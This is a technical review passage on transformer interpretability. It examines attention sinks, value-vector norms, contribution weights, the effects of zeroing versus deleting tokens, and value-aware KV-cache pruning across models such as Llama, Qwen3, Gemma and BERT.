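Cunningham and Cirone reduce this risk by comparing a token's vector first with the output of its own head, then with the combined output of all the heads in the layer. In the second comparison, the weights sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, so a head that writes little gets small scores. A vector can also support its own head's output while opposing the layer's.

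A constant shared by every token still distorts contribution weights. Adding (0, 5) to all three vectors in the example changes the output to (0.52, 5.10) and the contribution weights to 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. The most attended token now appears to supply most of the output, almost entirely because of the added constant.

### How much direction matters in Llama-3.1-8B

Cunningham and Cirone measured how well each factor accounts for contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B, using the version of those weights that compares vectors with the layer's output. For each regression, they drew 5 million data points from 32 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. Each regression fitted the contribution weight as a constant times the product of the chosen factors. The table gives R², the share of variance explained.

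| Factors multiplied together | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight and length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length and cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For tokens after the first, adding length to the attention weight raises the figure from 0.449 to 0.579, while adding direction raises it to 0.834. The results on maths problems are similar, at 0.455, 0.587 and 0.863.

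These regressions predict a product from its own factors, so using all three would give an R² of exactly 1 by definition. The figures therefore show how much of the formula's variation comes from each factor. Testing whether the formula correctly measures a token's importance requires outside evidence, such as the effect of removing tokens.

Direction also has a built-in advantage because the cosine is the only factor that can be negative. Weight times length can predict the size of a contribution but never a negative sign. (The main text describes the figures as the plain products used here, but an appendix describes them as regressions on logarithms, which would discard the signs.) The factors are also not independent, because a heavily weighted vector pulls the output towards itself, which raises its cosine.

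Cunningham and Cirone conclude that direction matters more than length. This holds for later tokens, but when all tokens are included, weight and length together explain more (0.489) than weight and direction (0.305). This is probably because the first token has very large attention weights but short vectors, and only length corrects for that. Without the first token, lengths may vary too little to matter much.

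A separate measurement also suggests that direction matters more than length among ordinary tokens. Cunningham and Cirone used entropy, which is higher for a more even spread, to measure how widely each head spreads its scores over the tokens after the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy was 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for norm-weighted attention and 2.27 for the absolute values of the contribution weights, equivalent to even spreads over about 14, 13 and 10 tokens. Including length barely narrows the set of contributing tokens, while including direction narrows it noticeably.

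The paper also reports the average score of the first token in three Llama models.

| Score | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the 8B model, the first token gets 71% of the attention but supplies only 14% of the output, measured along the output's direction. Most of the drop comes from accounting for the length of the value vectors.

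The figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimal places, which is probably a copying error. The text gives 0.708 and 0.142 for the 8B model, so the 3B figures are more likely to be wrong. Cunningham and Cirone say that contribution weights reduce the first token's share further than norms do, but in the 1B model they raise it from 0.147 to 0.243. So only the 8B figures reliably support the claim, and the difference in that model is small.

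Even that comparison is uncertain. The formula for the norm-weighted average doesn't divide by the total for each position, so 0.159 may not be a share. The 0.142 is an average of positive and negative values, so the first token could contribute strongly in some heads and oppose the output in others.

### What the head's own output doesn't show

A contribution weight measures how much a token adds along the direction of the output, but later layers may respond to a different direction. As in the [SEP] puzzle, the effect of a small change in o_i on the model's error L depends on the gradient ∂L/∂o_i. The contribution weight uses o_i/‖o_i‖² in place of this gradient. In the three-token example, if later layers use only the second entry of the output (0.52, 0.10), the third token supplies all of that entry, although its contribution weight is 0.04.

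*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compares each token's vector with a direction that matters for a particular prediction. In its final step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix U to give every word in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A token's direct effect on the logit of word w is therefore the dot product of its vector t_ij with U_w, the column of U for that word. Subtracting each token's effect on another word's logit shows which tokens made the model prefer, for example, "has" to "have".

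By the later layers, each position holds a mixture of several input tokens, so ALTI-Logit uses ALTI scores to divide each position's contribution to a logit among those tokens. Suppose one position adds 10 to a logit and half its content came from a given input token, while another adds 4 and a quarter of its content came from the same token. ALTI-Logit credits that token with 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

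Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested ALTI-Logit on 29,000 examples in which the model must match a verb to its subject. They scored each method by how high it ranked the subject, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. In GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit averaged 0.81 and AttnLRP averaged 0.63. In Llama-3.2-1B the order reversed, with 0.62 for ALTI-Logit and 0.81 for AttnLRP. In the Llama examples they display, ALTI-Logit also gave high importance to the start token.

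Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal. One difference between the methods is that ALTI-Logit takes the attention weights as given, while AttnLRP also assigns credit to the queries and keys that produced them. Contribution weights also take the attention weights as given, so they leave out any influence a token has on where the head attends.

Some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the prediction of any word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to almost nothing. A few neurons in the feed-forward networks write long vectors almost entirely into those dimensions. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), such dimensions account for a substantial share of the residual stream's length.

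These vectors still affect the model through normalization. They make the stream longer, so the final layer normalization divides it by a larger number, which shrinks the logits and makes the model less confident. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that in versions of GPT-2 without layer normalization, replacing the neurons' outputs with their averages hardly changed the predictions. A long vector in an ignored direction can therefore affect the predictions through its length alone, and a projection onto a single word's logit would miss this effect. The evidence comes from feed-forward neurons, but attention heads write to the same stream, so the same may apply to them.

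Later attention heads also read some directions more than others. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the models' weights to compare the directions each head writes to with the directions every later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, the earlier head's write directions matched the directions the later head reads to compute its value vectors significantly less well than random directions would in 65% of head pairs, and significantly better in 25%. Much of what one head writes may therefore never reach another head's value vectors, however long the written vector is.

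Wang also deleted pairs of directions from the residual stream and measured how well the models could still copy a repeated sequence of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting two directions chosen mainly from the heads' weights removed 89.5% of the benefit of having seen the sequence before. Deleting the two entries with the largest typical values removed only 36.5%. But both deletions raised the error on ordinary text by more than 8 nats, so the model could barely predict text.

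GPT-2 large gives a cleaner comparison because deleting the two chosen directions raised the error on ordinary text by only 1.3 nats, and deleting the two largest entries raised it by only 1.8. The first deletion removed 81.8% of the copying benefit, while the second increased it by 19%. The directions that mattered most for copying were almost perpendicular to the largest entries, so the size of the values in the stream was a poor guide to their importance for copying.

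## Whether an attention sink's short value vector affects the output

Researchers disagree about whether an attention sink's short value vector affects the output. Some think it has no effect, so a head that puts nearly all its attention on the sink adds almost nothing to the output. Cunningham and Cirone argue that the vector, though short, points against the other tokens' value vectors and cancels what those tokens would otherwise add up to through many small attention weights.

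A short output is expected whether the sink's value vector is inert or cancels something, so it can't show which view is right. Setting the vector to zero while leaving the attention weights unchanged would test this. The model's predictions should get worse if the vector was cancelling something, and little should change if it was inert.

### Attention to the sink as an off switch

Fu and colleagues take the first view, describing attention to the first token as a gate on the head's output. Su and colleagues say the small value vectors at sinks are a key observation that validates this theory.

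*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* proves that, in the limiting case where a head puts all its attention on one token and must output nothing, that token's value vector must be exactly zero, because no other term can cancel it. If the head puts a small share ε of its attention elsewhere, the other tokens can cancel a contribution no longer than ε times their longest value vector. In the paper's toy training runs, the models learned a sink with a value vector near zero instead of spreading attention over vectors that cancel. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token gets 71% of the attention on average, and the tokens that share the remaining 29% could cancel a substantial contribution from it.

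Su and colleagues also cite a finding that quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, hurts performance disproportionately when applied to sinks' value vectors. This finding is equally consistent with the vectors carrying something important and with the inert view. At each position that gives a sink 90% of its attention, a rounding error of length 0.1 in the sink's value vector adds an error of length 0.09 to the output, even if the correct vector is zero.

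### Small vectors that oppose the rest

In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token's transformed value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with other tokens' vectors, which have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues measured a similar opposition in five models. Cunningham and Cirone say that existing theories don't explain it, but the cancelling vector in Guo and colleagues' toy model is at least a possible explanation.

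A cosine of −0.2 is weak, but the sink's vector opposes the average of the other tokens' vectors more strongly when a head spreads its remaining attention widely. Averaging many vectors preserves the direction they share and cancels most of their differences. If the other tokens' vectors all have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, an even average of many of them has a length of about √0.2, or 0.45. The sink's cosine with that average is −0.2/0.45, or about −0.45.

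To describe the effect on a head's output, let α be the attention weight on the sink and f_1 its transformed value vector. Let w be the average of the other tokens' transformed vectors, using their attention weights rescaled to sum to 1. The output is then α f_1 + (1 − α) w, and its squared length is

‖o‖² = α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where s is the length of f_1, κ is the length of w, and γ is their dot product, which equals sκ times their cosine. (Cunningham and Cirone's main text describes κ as the average length of the other vectors, but the derivation in their appendix requires the length of the average, which can be much shorter.)

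This formula is exact for any single position, but it becomes a model when κ and γ are treated as constants for a whole head. To check this, Cunningham and Cirone fitted straight lines to the length of (1 − α)w and to its dot product with f_1, as functions of α. The median R² across heads was above 0.8 for the length and above 0.7 for the dot product in most layers. Part of that fit is automatic, since both quantities must reach zero when α = 1.

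Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

αs² + (1 − 2α)γ − (1 − α)κ² = 0

and therefore

α_min = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + s²)

The denominator is the squared distance between f_1 and w, so it is positive unless the two vectors are identical. As α rises from 0 to 1, the output moves along the line from w to f_1, and α_min gives the point on that line closest to zero.

Suppose κ = 1, s = 0.3 and the cosine is −0.2, so γ = −0.06. Then α_min = 1.06/1.21, or about 0.88, and the output there has a length of about 0.27. This is slightly shorter than the 0.30 it would have if all the head's attention were on the sink. The table compares this case with three others, all with s = 0.3.

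| Other tokens' average | Cosine with the sink | Sink attention at the minimum | Minimum length | Length at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| Length 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| Length 1 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| Length 0.45, from an even average | −0.45 | 0.63 | 0.187 | 0.300 |

Cunningham and Cirone found that the output is shortest at a sink weight well below 1 in a head of Llama-3.1-8B, and they attribute this to opposition. But the minimum occurs at α < 1 whenever the cosine is less than s/κ, which is 0.3 in the first three rows. A sink perpendicular to the other vectors, or even slightly aligned with them, can therefore produce a dip too, so the dip's size and position are better evidence of opposition than its existence.

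The last row shows that opposition can matter much more when attention is spread out. At α = 0.71, the first token's average share of attention in Llama-3.1-8B, the other tokens add 0.13 along their shared direction, and the sink cancels about 0.095 of that, or 73%. But the sink also adds 0.19 in a perpendicular direction, so the whole output is 0.19 long with the sink's vector and 0.13 long without it. In this example, the sink shortens the output only when α is below about 0.57. With a sink vector of length 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.8.

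So "suppression" describes what happens along the shared direction better than what happens to the output as a whole. Cunningham and Cirone similarly distinguish a part of the sink's vector that cancels drift along the shared direction from a perpendicular part that keeps the output from pointing in that direction.

They illustrated this by plotting one head's outputs with and without the sink's value vector. They drew a cone around the average direction of the other tokens' value vectors, wide enough to contain 90% of those vectors. The short outputs lay outside the cone when the sink's vector was present, and all fell inside when it was set to zero. The second result is almost guaranteed, because the output is then a positively weighted sum of vectors that mostly lie in the cone. The plot shows that the sink changes the direction of short outputs, but not that the change helps the model.

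### Setting the sink's value vector to zero

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether the sink's value vector affects the output by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layers with attention sinks. On 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell towards zero. They don't give the size of the rise in the paper's text, so the result is evidence that the vector has an effect, but not that the effect is large.

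Fu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two Qwen3 models and reached the opposite conclusion. They set the first token's value vector to zero, either in every head or only in heads that give the token more than 75% of their attention on average. They measured accuracy on nine benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Model | Heads changed | Average of nine tests (%) | MMLU (%) |
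|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.36 | 75.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 64.10 | 50.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | Sink attention above 75% | 70.38 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 65.90 | 74.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Sink attention above 75% | 67.09 | 79.05 |

Fu and colleagues call the loss from changing all heads negligible, which is fair for the 14B model's average but not for the 8B model's results. On MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, the 8B model lost half of its advantage over guessing. Its HellaSwag score fell from 74.97% to 61.02%, but its accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K barely changed, from 87.64% to 87.57%.

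The all-heads result therefore agrees with Cunningham and Cirone's, and the choice of heads explains most of the apparent conflict. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of change no longer caused a loss on the same tests when it was limited to the strongest sink heads. Fu and colleagues didn't try zeroing the vector in an equal number of randomly chosen heads, so some of the difference may come from changing fewer heads.

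The result for the strongest sink heads is still good evidence for the inert view in those heads. Zeroing the vector changes a head's output by α‖f_1‖. If the vectors were equally long in every head, the change would be largest in the heads with the largest α, but Fu and colleagues found no loss there. The vectors may be especially short in those heads, as we would expect from the feedback loop in training, or what they add may have little effect on later layers.

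In heads with less sink attention, the first token may have a longer value vector that supplies something useful, so the harm need not come from losing an opposing vector. Cunningham and Cirone changed all the heads in each layer, so the rise in perplexity they found could come mainly from these heads. Removing only the part of the sink's vector that opposes the other tokens' average would test their explanation more directly.

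Other differences make it hard to apply the Qwen3 result to Llama. Perplexity responds to any loss of probability on the correct next token, while accuracy changes only if the model picks a different answer. Fu and colleagues also zeroed the vector after the model had filled its key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed. This makes the test milder, because the model had processed that text with the original vector in place.

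A trained model may also depend on a value vector that it could have learned to do without. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' diffusion language model did about as well with its sink token's value vectors fixed at zero throughout training. Zeroing a vector after training is more likely to hurt performance, because the later layers have adapted to what the vector added.

### The sink's vector as a shared constant

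*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) offers a third interpretation, based on models that handle several kinds of input. It describes the sink's contribution as a bias that the head adds to the output at every position. This bias always has the same direction, but its size varies with the attention the sink gets. A later layer could learn to use such a vector even if it is short and carries no information about the text.

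The paper supports this by doubling the component of each head's output along the sink's value vector, then rescaling the result to the output's original length. Performance improved consistently, which suggests that the direction is meaningful to later layers. But the test doesn't isolate the sink's own contribution, since other tokens' vectors also have components along that direction. If an output already points away from the sink's vector, the procedure turns it further away.

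### Image tokens that act as sinks

Vision-language models turn an image into a sequence of tokens and process them alongside the text. A few image tokens often receive heavy attention regardless of the question. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured what these tokens contribute in ten models, using questions about small objects in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention per image token and lay outside the object the question was about.

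For the seven models with strong image sinks, the table shows the layer where those sinks were strongest. The two middle columns give the length of a contribution divided by the length of the head's whole output, so the values can exceed 1 and need not add up to 1. The last column is the cosine between the outputs with and without the image sinks' contribution.

| Model | Image sinks' share of attention within the image | Image sinks' length relative to output | Text sink's length relative to output | Cosine |
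|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, the image sinks take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but the length of their contribution is only 3% to 16% of the output's length. Their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens.

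The contrast between those percentages overstates the effect of short value vectors, because the first counts only attention to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a single text token, the text sink, takes about 74% of the question's attention. That leaves at most about 26% for the image, so image sinks with 70% of the image's share would get no more than about 18% of the total, which is much closer to their value vectors' relative length of 11%.

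The text sink's figures are harder to reconcile with a strictly inert value vector. Its value vector is about as short as the image sinks', yet its contribution is 38% to 66% as long as the head's output. The contribution can be this large relative to the output because the output is also short when most of the attention goes to the text sink.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the image sinks' keys so that the sinks no longer attracted attention. In the same four models, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The attention went mostly to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21. The image sinks' value vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 with the text sink's, so the edit largely replaced one short vector with a similar one. The experiment shows that the models can do without the image sinks, but not that they can do without the text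 sink's vector.

Gemma-4 has the same kind of attention map, but its image sinks affect the output very differently. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so they can't reach the text sink. The image sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output. Changing their keys altered the predictions much more than in the other four models, especially in Gemma-4-12B. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to half of the question's attention moved to the text before the image. The image sinks therefore seem to substitute for text outside the window.

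The earlier paper *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that early layers may need image tokens mainly as somewhere to put attention. Blocking the text's attention to all image tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA-v1.5 7B cut accuracy on a visual question test from 61.95% to 57.41%. Moving all that attention onto one randomly chosen image token instead gave an accuracy of 61.98%.

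The token's value vector may still matter in the first layer. Text tokens could take over the image tokens' role in layers 2 to 7, but not in layer 1, where Fan and colleagues found that image and text tokens have very different value vectors. Heavily attended image tokens also matter in some later layers. Masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 9 to 15 lowered accuracy to 54.09%, while masking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93%.

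### Heavily attended tokens with long vectors

In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) argue that some text sinks also have long value vectors. They call these sinks "computationally active" and link them to hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers.

The SinkProbe detector calculates the average attention each token receives from later tokens and keeps the largest averages in each head. A simple classifier uses these averages to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. SinkProbe did better than six other attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The detector doesn't use value vectors, so its accuracy isn't evidence about their length.

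The evidence for long vectors comes from the length of the attention output. In Llama-3.2-3B, Binkowski and colleagues compared this length between hallucinated and correct answers at the tokens the classifier relied on. On the two datasets they show, the difference peaked in the middle layers, where the classifier's features were also most important. But a head's output usually also lengthens when it moves attention from a sink with a short vector to ordinary tokens, so a longer output doesn't show that any sink has a long vector. Binkowski and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational.

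They also use "sink" more broadly than most of the work on value-state drains. The highest-ranked token is almost always in the prompt and is typically the start token. Tokens ranked third or lower increasingly come from the generated answer and are often spaces, punctuation or formatting marks. Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation often gathers information from the preceding text, so attention to it isn't always spare attention. They suggest identifying tokens that absorb spare attention by looking for both a high attention weight and a short value vector. Gemma-4's image sinks would not meet both criteria.

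## Which score predicts the effect of removing a token

If a score measures how much a token matters, removing high-scoring tokens should change a model's behaviour more than removing low-scoring ones. Researchers have tested several scores this way, but their methods of removing tokens differ. Norm-weighted attention exactly gives the immediate effect of zeroing a token's value vector, but it can be badly wrong about the effect of deleting the token.

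### Zeroing a value and deleting a token

Zeroing token j's value vector takes its term out of a head's output and leaves the attention weights alone. With f_j short for f(x_j), the output changes from o to

o − α_j f_j

Deleting the token removes its key as well. The other tokens then take over its weight in proportion to the weights they already had, so each of their weights grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α_j). The output becomes

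(o − α_j f_j) / (1 − α_j)

This is w, the average of the other tokens' vectors using their rescaled weights, so deletion moves the output by

α_j ‖w − f_j‖

Zeroing a token's vector moves the attention output by α_j ‖f_j‖, the norm-weighted score. The effect of deleting the token depends instead on how far its vector is from the average of the others. The table compares the two effects in the three-token example, where the vectors are (−0.1, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2).

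| Token | Attention weight | Shift from zeroing its value | Shift from deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2.51 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this example, raw attention ranks the deletions correctly, while norm-weighted attention ranks the most damaging one last. But raw attention can also fail. If every token had the same vector, deleting any one of them would change nothing, whatever its attention weight.

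The deletion formula also avoids the problem of constants that every vector shares. Adding (0, 5) to all three vectors changes the effect of zeroing each one but not the effect of deleting it, because the constant cancels in w − f_j.

The streaming experiment with Llama-2-13B showed that a model can need a sink that adds almost nothing. If a sink takes 90% of a head's attention, deleting it multiplies every other weight by ten. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, give the same explanation. Zeroing the first token's value in every head of Qwen3-8B did much less damage. The models and measures differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the formula predicts this kind of gap.

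### Zeroing the highest and lowest scores

Cunningham and Cirone compared four scores in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They averaged each token's score in a head over the positions that could attend to it, then zeroed the transformed value vectors with the highest scores in each layer. If the score is good, perplexity should rise sharply. They also zeroed the vectors with the lowest scores, which should raise perplexity only slightly. Each layer's changes carried through to later layers.

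The scores were raw attention, norm-weighted attention, norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight, which also accounts for direction. On maths problems from GSM8K, raw attention was the worst predictor and the contribution weight was the best in all four models. Multiplying by the norm helped, dividing by the output's length helped marginally, and including direction helped most. The order was largely the same on web text. The paper plots the changes in perplexity without listing them, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences.

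Cunningham and Cirone also removed low-scoring tokens from Llama-3.1-8B while it answered questions from tests such as MMLU and BoolQ. With contribution weights, they could remove more tokens before accuracy fell.

They take the gain from dividing by the output's length as a sign that each head's influence on its layer matters. But at any one position, this divides the scores of every head and token in the layer by the same number, so it can't change their order. The gain must come from averaging over positions, where the division stops those with long outputs from dominating.

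Raw attention weights ignore vector length. They also sum to 1 in every head, so they can't distinguish a head with a large output from one with almost none. That may be a further disadvantage here, because the paper's description suggests that the ranking pools all the heads in a layer. If so, part of the benefit of norms comes from choosing the right heads rather than the right tokens within them.

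### Whether the test favours contribution weights

The test favours scores that include the value vector. It removes α_j f_j and leaves the key in place, so it doesn't measure how well raw attention predicts what would happen if the other weights grew. But the test isn't circular, because it measures the model's predictions after many more layers of computation. If it simply rewarded the score closest to the intervention, norm-weighted attention should have done best, since it gives the exact size of the shift in a head's output when one value vector is set to zero.

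Accounting for direction may help because the test removes many vectors at once. If the vectors partly cancel, the sum of their lengths overstates their combined effect. Signed contribution weights add up to the share of the output that is lost, measured along the output's own direction. For the opposing vectors (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5) from the earlier example, the norm scores total 6.08, but removing both moves the output by only 1. Their contribution weights are 0.5 each and total 1, which matches the loss of the whole output. Direction might help less in a test that removed one token at a time.

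The treatment of sinks matters more. In the main test, Cunningham and Cirone did not remove any token whose cosine similarity with the start token was above 0.95. They wanted to measure the importance of meaningful tokens, and removing sinks did disproportionate damage under the attention-based and norm-weighted scores. When they allowed sinks to be removed, zeroing the tokens with the most raw attention made the models collapse immediately, while zeroing those with the highest contribution weights caused a smoother decline.

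They interpret the collapse as a failure of raw attention, which ranked the sinks as the most critical tokens. But in this test, a score succeeds if removing its top tokens does the most damage, so the collapse favours raw attention. Contribution weights ranked ordinary tokens better but underrated the sinks.

Zeroing such short vectors could break a model even though their keys are still there, possibly because the keys change in later layers. Zeroing the first token's value removes its entire attention output, which Peng and colleagues linked to the long residual-stream vector behind the sink. Without that vector, the sink might not form, and attention would change throughout the model much as it does after deletion. Neither study tested this explanation by zeroing values only in the early layers.

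Most of the scores make the opposite error on Qwen3-8B. The model relies on several sinks, and these scores ranked some of them as unimportant. Its predictions therefore deteriorated early when Cunningham and Cirone removed low-scoring tokens without protecting sinks.

Contribution weights also had a smaller advantage when used to rank vectors across the whole model instead of within each layer. Results became less stable in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, probably because scores from different layers aren't comparable.

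### Value Zeroing

Another approach is to use the measured effect of removal as the score. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which sets token j's value vector to zero in all the heads of one layer and measures the cosine distance between the layer's new output at position i and the original. The score therefore reflects the whole layer, including the residual stream, normalization and the feed-forward network.

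The method leaves the queries and keys unchanged because removing the token's input vector would also change the attention weights, so the result would no longer describe the original pattern of attention. The drawback is that the calculation has to rerun part of the layer for each token, while norm-weighted attention needs only one pass through the model.

The scores were tested on BERT using sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", for example, "pictures" calls for "were" instead of "was". Raw attention was worse than random scores at identifying the determining word. Norm-weighted attention did much better, and Value Zeroing did best.

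Mohebbi and colleagues replaced each input word in turn with a token for an unknown word and measured how much BERT's probability for the correct answer fell. Replacing "pictures" in the example lowered that probability by 0.99. They combined most of the scores across layers using rollout, which multiplies the layers' score matrices. The table gives the rank correlation between each combined score and the drop in probability, before and after they fine-tuned BERT on the grammar task.

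| Score | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms with the residual stream | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms with the residual stream and layer normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Norm-weighted attention predicts the effect of removing a token better than raw attention does, but even Value Zeroing only weakly predicts how tokens rank by that effect. This is partly because replacing an input word changes its keys and queries as well as its value, and those changes spread to other tokens.

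Including the residual stream makes the account of each layer more complete but the predictions worse. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that a position's residual vector already contains context from earlier layers, so treating all of it as the position's own content is misleading. This is a good objection to reading the low context-mixing ratio as evidence that BERT uses little context, though the ratio still correctly describes how much one layer adds. Within one layer, the residual stream can't change the order of the other tokens' norms, so the predictions probably get worse because of how the layers are combined.

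The same group later tested the scores on speech in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023). They used 1,000 French recordings containing words such as "livre" and "livres", which sound the same. A speech recognition model has to use another word, such as "les", to choose the spelling. Across five models, Value Zeroing and norm-weighted attention mostly agreed about where the models used this other word, while raw attention was nearly uniform and less informative.

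In the Whisper models, which have an encoder for audio and a decoder for text, both scores suggested that the decoder relied on the word it had already written. Removal tests supported this, since silencing "les" in the recording hardly affected confidence in the next word, while hiding the written word from the decoder lowered it considerably. In models with only an encoder, silencing the recording was enough to lower confidence. These tests support both scores over raw attention, but they don't show which of the two better predicts the effect of removing a token.

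### Dropping tokens from memory

One practical use of these scores is deciding which tokens to drop from a language model's key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, so some methods save memory by deleting both the keys and the values of the tokens that seem least important.

In 2024, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe proposed multiplying attention by the length of the value vector when choosing what to drop. In their method, Value-Aware Token Pruning (VATP), token k's score is

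I_k = S_k ‖v_k‖₁

where S_k is the attention the token has received and ‖v_k‖₁ is the Manhattan length of its value vector before the output matrix. They chose this length because it gave an average score of 28.00 on four question-answering tasks, compared with 27.70 for the Euclidean length. The difference is too small to settle which is better.

Used alone, this formula would tend to drop sinks, with the consequences described above. VATP therefore keeps the first 20 tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat and the first 40 in Vicuna-7B, regardless of their scores.

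Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe added VATP to two existing methods that ranked tokens by attention alone: H2O, which uses all the attention a token has received so far, and Scissorhands, which uses only recent attention. They set the memory budget to half the length of the prompt and tested the methods on 16 long-text tasks. The averages below are calculated from their results on the individual tasks.

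| Model and method | Attention only | With VATP | Full memory | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, H2O | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 12 of 16 |
| Llama-2, Scissorhands | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 13 of 16 |
| Vicuna, H2O | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 12 of 16 |
| Vicuna, Scissorhands | 29.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 | 14 of 16 |

The gains are consistent, but VATP both includes the value norm in its score and always keeps the opening tokens, so the results don't show how much the value norm contributed. Attention alone would usually keep the sinks, but not necessarily all of the first 20 or 40 tokens, which may include instructions.

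In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) made a more direct comparison while reducing the cache by 60%. They ranked tokens by accumulated attention, with and without the Manhattan length of the value vector. The summary scores below measure word overlap with a reference summary, and the question-answering scores are the percentage of exact answers. The last column is for a method that lets some layers keep more tokens than others within the same total budget.

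| Model and task | Full memory | Attention only | Attention times value norm | Uneven budget across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, arXiv summaries | 39.09 | 26.75 | 26.84 | 29.75 |
| Gemma-7B, government report summaries | 37.61 | 26.76 | 27.03 | 28.43 |
| Gemma-7B, HotpotQA | 55 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 72 | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Gemma-7B, Qasper | 50 | 6 | 6 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | 65 | 54 | 58 | 60 |

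Including the norm made little difference except for Llama on Qasper, where the four-point gain amounts to four questions out of 100. Including it also lowered Gemma's score on arXiv papers from 55.09 to 53.90 on another measure of summary quality, based on similarity of meaning. Changing the budget for each layer helped far more, raising Llama's score on HotpotQA by 20 points. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer combined attention across heads before ranking the tokens, which may have obscured benefits within individual heads.

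A second 2026 comparison is less direct. *SELKV* (Bouyahiaoui, Boutorh and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies attention by the value norm, but usually merges the tokens it removes into ones it keeps. With merging off and 25% of the cache kept in Llama-3.1-8B, its average score was 39.69, compared with 39.79 for SnapKV, which ranks tokens by attention alone, and 40.54 for the full cache. The result gives no sign that the norm helps, but the two methods also choose tokens differently across heads, so the small gap doesn't isolate the norm's effect.

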